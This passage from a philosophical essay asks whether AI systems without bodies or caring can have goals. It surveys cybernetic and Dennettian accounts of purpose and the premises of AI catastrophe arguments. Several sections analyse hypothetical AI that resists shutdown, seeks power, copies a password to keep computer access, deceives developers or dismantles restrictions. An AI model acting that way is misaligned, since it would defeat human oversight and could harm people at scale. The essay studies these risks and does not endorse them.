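Suppose instead that the model is fully competent but none of its states is about paperclips, wire or anything else. Its behaviour would be the same. Jaeger accepts that algorithms outperform people at many tasks, and Hanna accepts that machines imitate some human achievements more and more closely. A critic could argue that meaningless states lead to different behaviour, but that would again be a claim about competence and would need the same tests.

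The critics can best defend the practical importance of their claim about meaning by pointing to the predictions people make when they use the word "goal". In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that programmers gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL" and then misled themselves with the names. He suggested calling such a part "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood something. Mitchell finds the same habit in recent talk about AI, such as in a claim by Demis Hassabis of DeepMind that the goal of AlphaGo, the company's Go-playing program, was to beat the best human players.

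When someone says that a fox's goal is to catch a rabbit, listeners also expect the fox to avoid injury, return to the hunt after a disturbance, and hunt again tomorrow. People learned to expect this from animals that can starve. If someone says that the factory model's goal is to make paperclips, listeners may expect it to resist being replaced or to hide what it is doing, when it has only changed suppliers and disabled an alarm. Rao makes a similar complaint about the word "intention", which people apply harmlessly to thermostats and then to imagined superintelligences.

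*An Agent or a Tool?* (2025), which also draws on Heidegger, proposes a useful standard for describing an AI system as an agent. The description has to be better than the alternatives, especially when people are also involved. Sometimes it seems good only because we don't understand how the system works. For the disabled alarm, an obvious alternative is that the owner connected a poorly understood tool to safety equipment.

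This is a good reply. The instrumental convergence thesis predicts behaviour from the possession of a goal, so anyone who uses it should be able to make the same prediction without the word "goal". In some cases they can. Suppose G0034 is a process that estimates how many paperclips each available action would produce and selects the action with the highest number. If its estimates take account of being switched off, it will tend to select actions that keep it running, even if nothing matters to it, because a machine that is off makes no paperclips. Deep Blue protected its queen in much the same way, but it did nothing to protect its power supply because its calculations covered only chess. The prediction therefore depends on what a system's calculations include and how far ahead they reach. The critics are right that we can't predict a system's behaviour from a name, but we can't predict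 it from the system's lack of caring either. Their reply gives us a reason to examine a system before predicting what it will do, but no reason to expect it to be harmless.

### If no stake means no lasting ends

Thomson and Jaeger both doubt that a system with nothing at stake would set its own ends. They may be right, but a harmful end could come from the owner's instruction, or from training without anyone having chosen it. Jaeger would say that an end produced by training still came from outside, because people supplied the data and the training objective. That is true, but the end may not be what those people wanted. To give us reason to worry less, he would have to show that ends from outside stay close to what somebody intended.

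The critics would have a stronger case if they argued that an AI without bodily needs may not persist in its goals. The fox goes back to hunting because it gets hungry again, but the factory model has no hunger, so it might stop pursuing paperclips once the instruction disappeared from its input or someone typed a more urgent request. Researchers can test this by interrupting a system halfway through a task, removing the reminders, and seeing whether it resumes. If systems regularly failed to resume, that would be real evidence against the idea that an AI would work towards one outcome for years.

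The critic would still have to rule out other sources of persistence. A few lines of software can put the owner's instruction back into the model's input every hour, and the factory will then keep pursuing paperclips even though it feels no hunger. Jaeger points out that people can store and reload an algorithm. This means the algorithm doesn't have to struggle to survive, but also that it can resume its work after a gap that would have killed the fox.

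Having no stake can also remove a reason for restraint. A worker who smelled smoke would probably switch the heat alarm back on, if only because she was in the building, a reason an AI without a body would lack. Thomson describes the worry that a superintelligent system might have no overriding commitment to human interests.

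## What is the least a system must do to count as having a goal?

The embodiment critics complain that the word "goal" leads people to expect things of a machine that its behaviour doesn't justify. Their complaint is easier to judge with a minimal definition of a goal, one that a machine could meet without caring about anything. The best-known attempt at such a definition came from weapons research.

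### The torpedo

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build an anti-aircraft predictor. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* explains that the device was meant to use tracking data to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. Wiener and Bigelow then wrote about purpose in general with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. Their paper *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943) proposed classifying the behaviour of animals and machines in the same way, by how a thing affects its surroundings and how they affect it, regardless of what it is made of or how it works inside.

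"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) counts an object's behaviour as purposeful if an observer could interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the object stands in some definite relation to another object or event. A roulette wheel fails this test because its makers designed it to favour no result. A clock also fails, although it is orderly and built for a purpose, because its hands are not moving towards any final position. A gun may serve its owner's purpose, but nothing in how it works makes it hit the target. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism passes because the seeking is part of how it works.

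The torpedo works by *negative feedback*, meaning the remaining error controls what it does next. If the ship turns away, the error grows and the torpedo changes course to reduce it. This also removes an old puzzle about how a purpose could let something that has not happened yet influence what happens now. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter of the book *The Things We Do*, explains that all the causes are in the present, but they form a loop. The torpedo's rudder changes its heading, the heading changes the error, and the error moves the rudder again.

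Rosenblueth and colleagues' definition was more than a new label for familiar behaviour, because comparing machines with animals led them to a medical hypothesis. A machine that chases a light overshoots if it corrects itself too strongly. It then corrects even more strongly in the other direction, and swings more and more widely until it misses. They noticed that patients with damage to the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, do much the same when they lift a glass of water. The hand is steady at rest but swings further from side to side as the glass approaches the mouth, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the main job of the cerebellum is to control this kind of feedback.

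They also noticed that systems pursue goals with different degrees of skill. An amoeba moves towards whatever attracts it, while a cat runs to where the mouse is going to be. A person throwing a stone at a moving target has to anticipate the paths of both the stone and the target. The same definition of purpose covers all these cases, but it is much harder to escape from something that can predict where you are going.

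The paper is unclear about whether purposeful behaviour requires feedback. It classes a frog's strike at a fly as purposeful but without feedback, because the strike is too fast for the frog to correct once it has started. Yet it also says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, suggests that "feedback" has two meanings here, since a signal from the fly starts the strike but no further signal guides it. The functional goals in the factory involve correction along the way, so they are closer to the torpedo's behaviour than to the frog's.

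### Taylor's objections

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought the definition of purpose in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943) left out real purposes and included things that had none. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he pointed out that even the 1943 paper's definition of behaviour was very wide. It counted any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings, so a still object is behaving if the objects around it are moving. The definition of a goal was hardly narrower. It required only a final condition in which the thing reaches a definite relation to something else, and almost everything ends up in some such relation. A boulder that rolls down a hill and stops against a fence has reached such a condition, but nobody thinks it was trying to get there.

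Taylor's other objection was that the object of a purpose may not exist. Someone can search every pocket for keys that are at the bottom of a lake. The search has a purpose, but the keys send no signals to guide it, whereas a torpedo's target gives off or reflects sound.

This is a good objection to the 1943 paper's phrase "signals from the goal", but a weaker one to the idea of correction. When a thermostat turns on the furnace in a cold room, the warm room does not exist yet either. The thermostat needs only a reading of the present temperature and a setting to compare it with. Similarly, the person looking for keys moves on from each empty pocket to the next and would stop if she found them. Her behavior counts as a search for keys because of what she would do in various circumstances, including some that never arise. The same answer applies to a factory model that is trying to fill an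 empty warehouse with paperclips that nobody has made.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor in *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, which appeared with his comments and rejoinder in the October 1950 issue of Philosophy of Science. According to Nahas, they widened their definition of purposeful behaviour to include things that do not supply their own energy, such as a compass needle or a weighted roulette wheel. They also gave an example, quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, of a car that follows a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down. They asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls guided it instead of a human driver.

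If a car is heading for a man, whether a human or a machine is steering matters a great deal to a court, and to anyone asking whether the car wanted him dead. It makes no difference to how he should get out of the way, unless a human driver is likely to change their mind. Max Tegmark, a physicist who writes about the risks of AI, makes the same point in *Life 3.0* (2017) with a heat-seeking missile. Someone being chased by one would not be reassured to hear that machines can't have goals. Tegmark means "goal" in the narrow sense of goal-oriented behaviour, and in that sense he is plainly right. The missile is good evidence that a system can do harm without caring about its goal. Arguments about catastrophe need more than goal-oriented behaviour, and the missile is much weaker evidence for them, because it does one thing for less than a minute and cannot obtain more fuel or prevent anyone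 from building defences.

### Marbles and pendulums

Taylor's boulder is a harder case than his missing keys. Later philosophers tried to exclude such cases by requiring two signs of a goal. A system is *persistent* if it adjusts when something pushes it off course, and *plastic* if it can reach the same result from different starting points or by different routes. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* gives the example of how the body controls water in the blood. When someone drinks or sweats a lot, the kidneys and muscles change how much water they remove or release until the concentration returns to about 90%.

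But a marble in a bowl passes both tests. It rolls to the bottom from any point on the side, and it returns there if someone nudges it. A pendulum that comes to rest after a gust of wind passes them too. The philosopher Ernest Nagel admitted that, without a further condition, the description would fit nearly every process and so be useless.

Nagel thought the missing condition was a kind of complexity, with several independent factors governing the system's behaviour. Bedau objects that a pendulum can meet this condition without having a goal. If its weight hangs from a rubber band, its behaviour depends on the local temperature as well as on gravity. Requiring at least two independent forces to bring the system back doesn't solve the problem, because a pendulum with a steel weight and a magnet underneath meets that condition and still has no goal. Requiring the two forces to work together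 as well would exclude the kidneys and muscles, since each responds only to the water in the blood and not to the other. After considering further versions, Bedau concludes that the project fails because it tries to define goals without reference to value.

Nahas reaches a related conclusion with a different argument. He argues that a goal has to belong to an agent, and that the 1943 account fails to distinguish an organism's own purposes from those a maker gives to a machine. In his view, we can understand a machine's purpose only because we already understand what it means for an organism to act.

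Both may be right about what people ordinarily mean by a goal. But a sharp boundary matters less for judging danger than for defining the word. We can predict what a marble in a bowl will do from gravity and the bowl's shape, whether or not the marble counts as having a goal. It would be more useful to know when describing a system by its goal helps us learn something we could not easily work out another way.

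### When a goal helps with prediction

The philosopher Daniel Dennett built his account of belief and desire around this question. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987) he distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. We can work it out from the laws of physics. We can assume it will do what its designer built it to do, as most of us do with an alarm clock. Or we can treat it as having beliefs and desires, and expect it to do whatever would be sensible given them. This last strategy is the *intentional stance*.

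Somebody playing against a chess program could in principle predict its next move from the electrical state of the computer, but she would never finish the calculation. If she instead assumes that the program wants to win and can see the board, she can predict that it will probably move or defend its queen when she threatens it. She can make this prediction without having seen the position before, and it would still work if another company had written the program completely differently.

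The intentional stance therefore adds prediction across changed circumstances to the idea of feedback. It also explains why the marble is a poor example of a system with a goal. We can already predict the marble's path simply from gravity, so assuming that it wants to be at the bottom adds nothing and sometimes gives the wrong answer. If someone glues a small ledge halfway down the bowl, a marble that lands on the ledge stays there, while anything that was trying to reach the bottom and could move would go around. When the factory model loses its wire supplier, assuming that it is trying to produce more paperclips leads us to expect, correctly, that it will look for another supplier, which few people could have predicted by studying the billions of numbers in its network.

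Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, uses Dennett's idea to define a minimal kind of goal-directedness. A system has it if it aims for certain states in many different kinds of situation and tries to maintain them when something disturbs them, where "aims" and "tries" mean only that such descriptions help people to predict, understand or control the system. Bacteria qualify because they reliably avoid harmful substances. A pocket calculator doesn't qualify because it does nothing to bring about or protect any particular state, so saying that it wants to give correct answers doesn't help anyone predict what it will do.

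Dung argues that a goal is an objective pattern in a system's behaviour, which is there whether or not anybody looks for it. The intentional stance is a way of finding that pattern. This replies to the worry that goals exist only in the mind of whoever is making the prediction. Bedau raises a similar worry about theories on which a system has a goal only if people take an interest in it, since undiscovered animals surely have goals that nobody has thought about.

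But a system's behavior may fit more than one pattern. Dung says that the best way to predict a sufficiently complex language model is to treat it as having the goal of predicting text accurately. This may well be true of a model that has only learned to continue text. It is not very informative about the model in the factory, because an observer would still need to know what text is likely to follow when a supplier fails. The observer can predict this more quickly by assuming that the model is trying to make more paperclips, although that assumption may be wrong in ways that the first description is not. Which description is better depends on what one wants to predict, and people can check how often each predicts correctly.

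### How to measure it

In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Laurent Orseau and colleagues turn Dennett's contrast into a calculation. They describe a *device* by a rule that leads directly from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* by the goal that its outputs serve. An observer calculates how probable the system's behaviour would have been under each kind of description. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives the probability that the system is an agent. They illustrate the method with objects moving around a small grid.

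For example, suppose an object makes ten moves on a grid. Each time it has four options, one of which is best for reaching a certain square, and it takes the best option all ten times. A device that picks moves at random would take this path with probability 0.25<sup>10</sup>, or about one in a million. A goal-seeker that takes the best move 90% of the time would take it with probability 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.35, if its goal were that square. But the observer did not know the goal beforehand. If there were 100 equally likely goals, this probability must be divided by 100, which gives about 0.0035. (This ignores the small chance that a goal-seeker with one of the other 99 goals would take the same path.) The goal-seeker is therefore roughly 3,700 times as likely as the random device to produce this path.

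The path favours a goal-seeker by 3,700 to 1, but the final odds also depend on how common goal-seekers were thought to be beforehand. Someone who started out thinking that aimless devices were a thousand times more common should end up with odds of about 3.7 to 1 that the object is a goal-seeker. If one of its ten moves had been a mistake, and a goal-seeker makes each of the three possible mistakes equally often, the path would still favour a goal-seeker by about 135 to 1.

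The result depends much more on which alternatives the observer considers. Suppose all ten moves went north. A device with the rule "always go north" would produce that path every time. If the observer allowed for 100 such rules, all equally likely, the path would have a probability of 0.01 under the simple-device explanation, which would be favoured over goal-seeking by nearly 3 to 1. To tell the two apart, someone would have to put a wall in the way and see whether the system goes round it, as a goal-seeker should, or keeps bumping into it.

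*Discovering Agents* (2022), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, makes this kind of intervention part of the definition. Roughly, an agent is a system that would behave differently if its actions affected the world in a different way. Suppose a heater starts to cool the room whenever the thermostat switches it on. The thermostat will keep switching the heater on as the room gets colder, so by this standard the thermostat is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the heater, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that designed it does count as an agent.

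The same distinction applies to trained networks. A network that no longer learns may just repeat what used to work, even though its training would have produced different behavior in a different environment. This standard is demanding, and a system that fails it can still be dangerous in the environment it was trained for, just as the thermostat works well with an ordinary heater.

Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a graded measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). It measures how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that the system pursues a certain goal, with some allowance for mistakes, than by treating all its options as equally likely. In a made-up example with four possible moves, a system that always makes the best move would score 2 bits per move, the maximum, and one that moves at random would score zero. A system that makes the best move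 90% of the time would score about 1.4 bits. Researchers can apply the measure to a known goal or use it to look for the goal that best fits a system's behavior.

These measures make precise the claim that goal-directedness comes in degrees and is relative to particular goals. A system could score highly for reaching squares on a grid and zero for everything else. The measures can be applied to a system without a body, and without settling whether its states are about anything.

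### Will the goal still be there tomorrow?

The most serious difficulty is that a description can fit everything a system has done so far and fail as soon as the situation changes. This matters particularly for catastrophe, because nobody has observed an AI in a situation where it could have caused one. People who worry about AI have raised this objection, so it is not just a way to dismiss the risk.

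Any behaviour fits some goal. An observer could say that the object on the grid had the goal of making exactly the ten moves it made. There are 4<sup>10</sup> goals of this kind, one for every possible sequence. If the observer treated them all as equally likely, the goal-seeker would produce the path with a probability of 0.25<sup>10</sup>, the same as the aimless device, and its advantage of 3,700 to 1 would disappear. That figure came from the assumption that only 100 goals were worth considering. We have a good idea of which goals are likely in people and animals, since we have a lot of experience with them and share many of their needs. We know much less about which goals are likely in a neural network with a trillion adjustable numbers.

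Even if we consider only a few sensible goals, several may fit a system's past behavior. Suppose engineers test a simple heat-seeking missile many times and it always hits the aircraft. Their results fit both "it is trying to hit aircraft" and "it is trying to reach the hottest thing in view". When a pilot first drops a burning flare, only the second description correctly predicts that the missile will follow the flare. In the factory, a goal about paperclips and a goal about sensor readings can likewise fit the same past behavior. And if the model has never had a chance to stop people from switching it off, we can't tell from its past behavior whether it would.

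Researchers can test a goal description more strictly by fitting it to some of a system's behaviour and then checking whether it predicts cases they held back, preferably ones where rival descriptions disagree. In the invented example, an observer could use the first path to identify the likely goal, then move the object to a new starting point and add some walls. The observer would now be testing one goal instead of 100, so a second path of ten best moves would favour the goal-seeker over the aimless device by about 366,000 to 1. Rival goals such as "repeat the first ten moves" and "always go north" would immediately fail to predict the second path.

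This seems to me a good answer to the charge that talk of goals is empty, because a description that keeps passing such tests has captured something real about the system. It only partly answers the worry about catastrophe, because researchers can hold back only the kinds of cases they can produce, and they can't give an AI control of a country's power stations to see what happens. To extend the prediction that far, they need reason to think that whatever made it work in the tests will still be present. That reason would have to come from something other than the description's success in the tests, such as how training shaped the system, what its internal calculations include, or how the behaviour of similar systems changed as they moved to larger tasks.

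The embodiment critic needs a reason of this kind too, because predicting that the factory model's steering will fail outside the factory also goes beyond the observed cases. The model's lack of a body does not settle the matter on its own. Deep Blue's programmers knew that it would not defend its power supply because they had written its calculations, whereas the developers of a trained network have to find out what it calculates.

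## Which notion of goal do arguments for AI catastrophe need?

A torpedo has a functional goal, but that doesn't make it capable of taking over the world. An argument for AI catastrophe must therefore assume that the AI does more than steer toward a target. It might assume that the AI plans with a *world model*, an internal structure it can use to predict the results of its actions. It might also assume that the AI keeps pursuing the same outcome in situations unlike its training. The embodiment argument would weaken the case for catastrophe most if that case also required the AI's states to mean something, or success to matter to the AI. Whether it does depends on the premises of the arguments for catastrophe.

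### Bostrom's theses and Omohundro's drives

The orthogonality thesis requires prediction and planning, because that is what Bostrom means by intelligence. But it only concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so it could be true even if most real systems lost their goals whenever circumstances changed.

Instrumental convergence requires more. Bostrom predicts that agents with many different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones "because they have instrumental reasons to do so". The argument works without the word "reasons", as it did for the process called G0034, even if only a creature that understands its situation has reasons, as a critic could object. The system needs only accurate predictions and a stable ranking of outcomes across many kinds of situation.

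Omohundro (2008) made a similar argument in *The Basic AI Drives* about "drives", his term for tendencies that appear in sufficiently advanced systems of any design unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In his view, goal-seeking systems will tend to model their own operation and improve themselves. They will then tend to clarify their goals and express them as a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009) gives the example of a chess player that also has to play checkers, and so needs a way to weigh the two games against each other.

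This argument requires more of the system than Bostrom's does, since the system needs a model of itself as well as of the world. Its goal also has to survive each round of self-improvement. A system with inconsistent preferences has no utility function to protect. Omohundro predicted that self-improvement would make behaviour more consistent, but this may not hold for every design.

### A theorem about keeping options open

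Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized part of this reasoning mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They consider an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward. A *policy* is a rule for what to do in each state, and an optimal policy collects at least as much reward over time as any other.

Suppose an agent stands in front of two doors. The left door leads to outcome A, where the agent stays for good. The right door leads to a junction, from which the agent can go to B, C or D and stay there. The agent is so patient that only the final outcome matters. Four different rewards, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. The left door is optimal in the six where A has the highest reward, and the right door is optimal in the other 18.

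If A is being switched off, and the other three are things the agent could do while running, then staying on is optimal for three-quarters of the assignments, whichever four rewards we started with. The theorem extends this to larger environments. Roughly, if one choice offers everything another offers, up to a relabelling of the states, and more, then the first choice is optimal for most ways of rearranging the rewards.

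The theorem makes strong assumptions: the environment is finite, the agent can see which state it is in, and its policy is truly optimal. The result about final outcomes also assumes a patient agent. "Most" refers to a count of possible rewards, but developers do not choose rewards at random. A developer who wants a system to accept being switched off is trying to get one of the six cases out of 24 in which it does, and the theorem does not show that she will fail. It also does not show that a trained network will maximise the reward its developers used in training. Finally, an agent can keep its options open without harming anyone.

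The theorem refers only to states and rewards, not to what they mean, so the proof would be the same if nobody had labelled A "switched off". It also doesn't require a world model, since a table listing the best action in every state would count as an optimal policy. But an optimal policy is by definition perfectly competent in its environment. A follower of Dreyfus can therefore accept the theorem but deny that a system without a body would come close to an optimal policy in the real world.

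### Objectives that leave something out

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell argues that if people leave something they care about out of a system's objective, a more capable system may give them a worse result. Suppose the objective in the paperclip factory includes the number of paperclips but not the temperature. A system with little control over the machines leaves the temperature roughly where it was, while a more capable one raises it to whatever level produces the most paperclips.

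In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) break down an extreme version of the argument, in which virtually any goal would lead to human extinction if a system pursued it far enough. They take no position on whether this is true. The first step is that people will specify their values imperfectly, because concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in terms of physics. The second is that an imperfect goal gives a system an incentive to disrupt its surroundings, since it can take almost anything apart for resources. The third is that enough disruption kills people, who depend on their bodies and environment. The fourth is that restrictions will not stop a sufficiently powerful system, which might work through people, copy itself, dismantle whatever enforces the restrictions, or do something nobody foresaw.

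Much of this concerns the world and the people who set the goal. The system's part is to find disruptive plans and get around obstacles. Kovarik and colleagues simply assume that it is capable of arbitrarily powerful optimisation, which the embodiment critic can reasonably dispute.

But the critic's view would strengthen the first step of the argument. If a system's states have no proper connection to the things people talk about, its makers are even less likely to give it the goal they intended. Poor grounding could therefore make a system worse at getting around restrictions but more likely to pursue the wrong goal.

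### Carlsmith's planning systems

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), is more explicit about the kind of system he has in mind. It has three properties:

- **Advanced capability:** it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, engineering or persuasion.
- **Agentic planning:** it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
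- **Strategic awareness:** those models represent with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the environment.

Carlsmith then argues that it will become feasible to build such systems and that people will have strong incentives to do so. The next step is that it will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than systems that do but still look attractive to use. The remaining steps are that some systems will seek power on a scale that causes more than a trillion dollars of damage, that some of this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power, and that this would be an existential catastrophe.

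Carlsmith's conclusion requires only that a system's predictions be reliable enough for its plans to work. Strategic awareness seems to involve meaning as well, because a model can't represent something accurately unless it is about something. This is probably the embodiment critic's best basis for objecting to any of these arguments. But if a system plans to keep its access to a computer by copying a password, the plan works if the system correctly predicts what the password will do. A critic who denies that any internal state is about the password can still accept that some state changes in step with it reliably enough for the plan to succeed.

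In a later report on AI systems that deceive their developers, Carlsmith assumes only that we can predict certain systems well by treating them *as though* they pursued goals. This assumption is close to Dennett's intentional stance. He also says that vagueness about agency is one of the most likely ways for arguments like his to mislead people.

### Two premises and four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) discuss a shorter argument with two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. They use "destroy" to cover extinction, near-extinction, or the loss of people's ability to control their own lives. They describe four ways in which humanity might survive. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming powerful enough, or people might ban the research. If powerful systems arrive,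 they might have goals that give them no reason to destroy us, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones.

The embodiment critic relies on a scientific barrier, and Cappelen and colleagues cite Dreyfus among the critics who expect one. But they consider a period of a few thousand years. It would be strange for the lack of a body to remain a barrier for that long, since engineers can build bodies, unless Dreyfus was right that the body must be very much like ours. Cappelen and colleagues point out that AI need not be superintelligent to be dangerous. Millions of systems with roughly human abilities could be enough if they ran large parts of the economy and its weapons.

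On this account, humanity is destroyed only if all four protections fail. Suppose the critic is 90% sure that the lack of a body will hold AI back permanently, and gives each of the other three protections an even chance of working if the earlier ones fail. The chance of destruction is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0125, or one in 80. The numbers are invented, but the calculation shows that someone can find the embodiment argument very convincing and still have reason to worry.

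The second premise depends more on goals. Cappelen and colleagues expect companies to build AI workers that promote the company's success over long periods, and companies often conflict with one another. They also expect AI systems to compete with people for resources and control. Humanity could survive if powerful systems were indifferent to us, but a system that ignored people and flew off into space would be useless to its makers, who would then work on one they could use.

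Svarc replies in *Defending Alignment* that conflict does not imply destruction, since countries have long-term goals, favour some people over others and come into conflict, but this alone doesn't show that they will destroy humanity. He also thinks the appeal to instrumental convergence is too weak. A father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that he should always want more. Svarc argues that Cappelen and colleagues need a much stronger claim, which they do not defend. He calls it *Instrumental Power Risk*: for a wide range of plausible goals, pursuing power would be a system's best way to get what it wants overall, even if this destroyed humanity.

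This is a good objection, and it applies equally to any argument that goes straight from Turner's theorem to catastrophe. However, Svarc also suggests that future systems might want to defer to people or avoid violent conflict, and these more hopeful possibilities depend on grounding too. To defer reliably, a system has to recognise what counts as deference in situations its developers never considered. If Dreyfus was right about relevance, that would be hard for a system without a body.

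### The premises side by side

The table marks what each premise asks of the AI system itself. A row of noes means that the premise is about people.

| Premise | Steering | Planning with a world model | Persistence in new situations | Meaning | Caring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonality: almost any goal can go with almost any intelligence | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Instrumental convergence: agents with many different goals pursue similar intermediate ones | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
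| Omohundro: systems improve themselves and clarify their goals | Yes | Yes, including a model of itself | Yes | No | No |
| Turner: optimal policies tend to keep options open | Yes, perfectly | No | Only within the assumed environment | No | No |
| Russell: people leave something out of the objective | No | No | No | No | No |
| Russell: the system damages what they left out | Yes | Not always | Yes | No | No |
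| Kovarik: the system gets around restrictions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Carlsmith: planning, strategically aware systems are feasible | Yes | Yes | Partly | Only on a strict reading of "represent" | No |
| Carlsmith: people have strong incentives to build them | No | No | No | No | No |
| Carlsmith: some seek power in unintended ways, and succeed | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Cappelen: AI becomes extremely powerful | Not always | Not always | Yes | No | No |
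| Cappelen: extremely powerful AI destroys humanity | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

None of the premises requires a cared-about goal. Most require something close to a represented goal, because a planning system must have some internal state that marks which predicted outcomes to choose. That state has to play the right part in the system's calculations, but whether it is also *about* the outcome, in the philosophical sense, doesn't affect which plan the system selects.

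### Do the arguments need a richer kind of intelligence?

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think the standard argument seems sound only because "intelligence" changes meaning between its premises. Häggström (2021) describes their objection in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. One premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They take this to be about *general intelligence*, which covers everything that people can think about, including ethics. The other premise is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They take this to be about *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to achieve whatever goals one has. If they are right, the conclusion does not follow from the premises.

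Müller and Cannon consider a superintelligent system whose goal is to win at Go. People who worry about AI suppose that it could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why it would not also work out that killing everyone is bad. They argue that if it can see what is relevant to winning, it should also see that reflecting on its goals is relevant. A follower of Dreyfus might sympathise, since Dreyfus also doubted that anyone could separate a sense of relevance from the rest of human understanding.

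Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A paperclip-making AI could ask whether it should protect ecosystems instead, but while deciding, it would still judge both goals by the number of paperclips that would result. Changing its goal would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it would keep the goal it had. An exception would be if a more powerful AI offered to maintain a mountain of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips in return for the change. Häggström also points out that a more intelligent system is less likely to accept false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. Whether it would accept that killing everyone is bad may therefore depend on whether moral claims can be true independently of anyone's goals, a question he does not settle.

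This answers the charge of equivocation by describing how a single kind of intelligence could make a system both powerful and indifferent to ethics. But it assumes that the system has one clear final goal that governs everything else. A trained network may have several conflicting tendencies, and reflection might change the balance between them, as it does in people. Müller and Cannon would then be right that reflection can change a system's goals, but this would not be very reassuring unless the change was reliably for the better.

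### Does a general agent need special desires?

*Artificial superintelligence and its limits* argues that the missing ingredient is *productive* desires, which can direct behaviour in many different situations. It compares beliefs to a map and desires to destinations, so better beliefs don't by themselves supply desires. A rabbit's desire to satisfy its hunger is productive because, together with the belief that there is salad nearby, it produces a desire to eat the salad. On this account, the chess program AlphaZero only has a desire to arrange pieces on a digital board into a winning position. It doesn't want to win chess matches; if it did, it might try to persuade people to play.

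The paper argues that an agent can acquire new desires only from those it already has or from an outside influence, and that unproductive desires cannot produce more productive ones. A chess program will therefore not become a general agent by getting better at chess. This seems a good reason to doubt stories in which a narrow system suddenly develops wide ambitions. The argument does not help much with the paperclip factory, because the paper counts maximising paperclips as a productive desire. A programmer can supply a productive desire from outside, and the factory owner did something similar by typing an instruction. The paper also adopts Dennett's account of belief and desire, so even productive desires do not require consciousness.

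### Agency in degrees

Dung offers a compromise between the minimal and the demanding notions. He measures agency along five dimensions, and a system can score high on one and low on another. The first is goal-directedness, which even bacteria have in a minimal form. At a higher level, a system predicts the outcomes of its actions and chooses the action with the highest expected value. A system that acts from habit, by contrast, has only learned which actions tend to be rewarded. Psychologists can tell the two apart in animals by making a familiar reward less attractive and seeing whether the animal stops working for it. The difference matters for risk because a system that predicts outcomes can find another way to reach its goal when the old one stops working.

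Autonomy is the ability to start acting without a prompt and to learn from the world. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without someone else's help. Dung scores plain language models low on both, since they wait for a prompt and produce only text. The factory software changes this by feeding the model new readings and carrying out its commands, although the network is the same. A whole system of software and machines can therefore have agency in Dung's sense even if the model alone has little of it.

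The remaining dimensions are long-term planning and *intentionality*, which Dung defines as acting for reasons. He proposes that a system has intentionality if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, and he leaves open whether there are other ways to have it. He assumes that it does not require consciousness, but calls that an open question too. He considers the first four dimensions relevant to whether an AI might seek power and disempower humanity. He finds the relevance of intentionality unclear, because a system that reflects on its goals might be harder to control, or it might be less inclined to seek power. We can therefore infer the least about the danger from the absence of intentionality, the most demanding part of human agency.

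### Catastrophe without an agent

Some routes to catastrophe need no agency in the AI, because people can supply it. A terrorist group could use a system that is very good at biology or breaking into computers, with its members choosing the target and stepping in wherever the work needed judgement. Cappelen and colleagues interpret a scientific barrier so strictly that it must also rule out this kind of misuse. Dung notes that a system with little autonomy or efficacy could still help some people suppress or kill others.

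The embodiment critic's position is harder to defend when people use an AI to cause harm, because those people have bodies and know their way around the physical world. The AI needs to be competent only at the parts of the task they cannot do themselves. But arguments about misuse don't show that an AI would pursue a harmful goal against the wishes of everyone who uses it. They support a different fear, that a person will direct the AI as a weapon. Nobody has to explain where the dangerous goal came from in that case, and the person can be deterred or arrested, or can have second thoughts.

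### Where the embodiment critic still has a case

The arguments about autonomous systems do depend on the systems having competence, planning and persistence, and a lack of grounding could undermine all three. This is clearest for planning, where small mistakes add up. Suppose a plan has 50 steps and the system gets each one right 95% of the time. If a single uncorrected mistake ruins the plan, it succeeds with probability 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 8%. If the system notices and repairs half of its mistakes, the chance of success rises to about 28%, and if it repairs nine out of ten, to about 78%.

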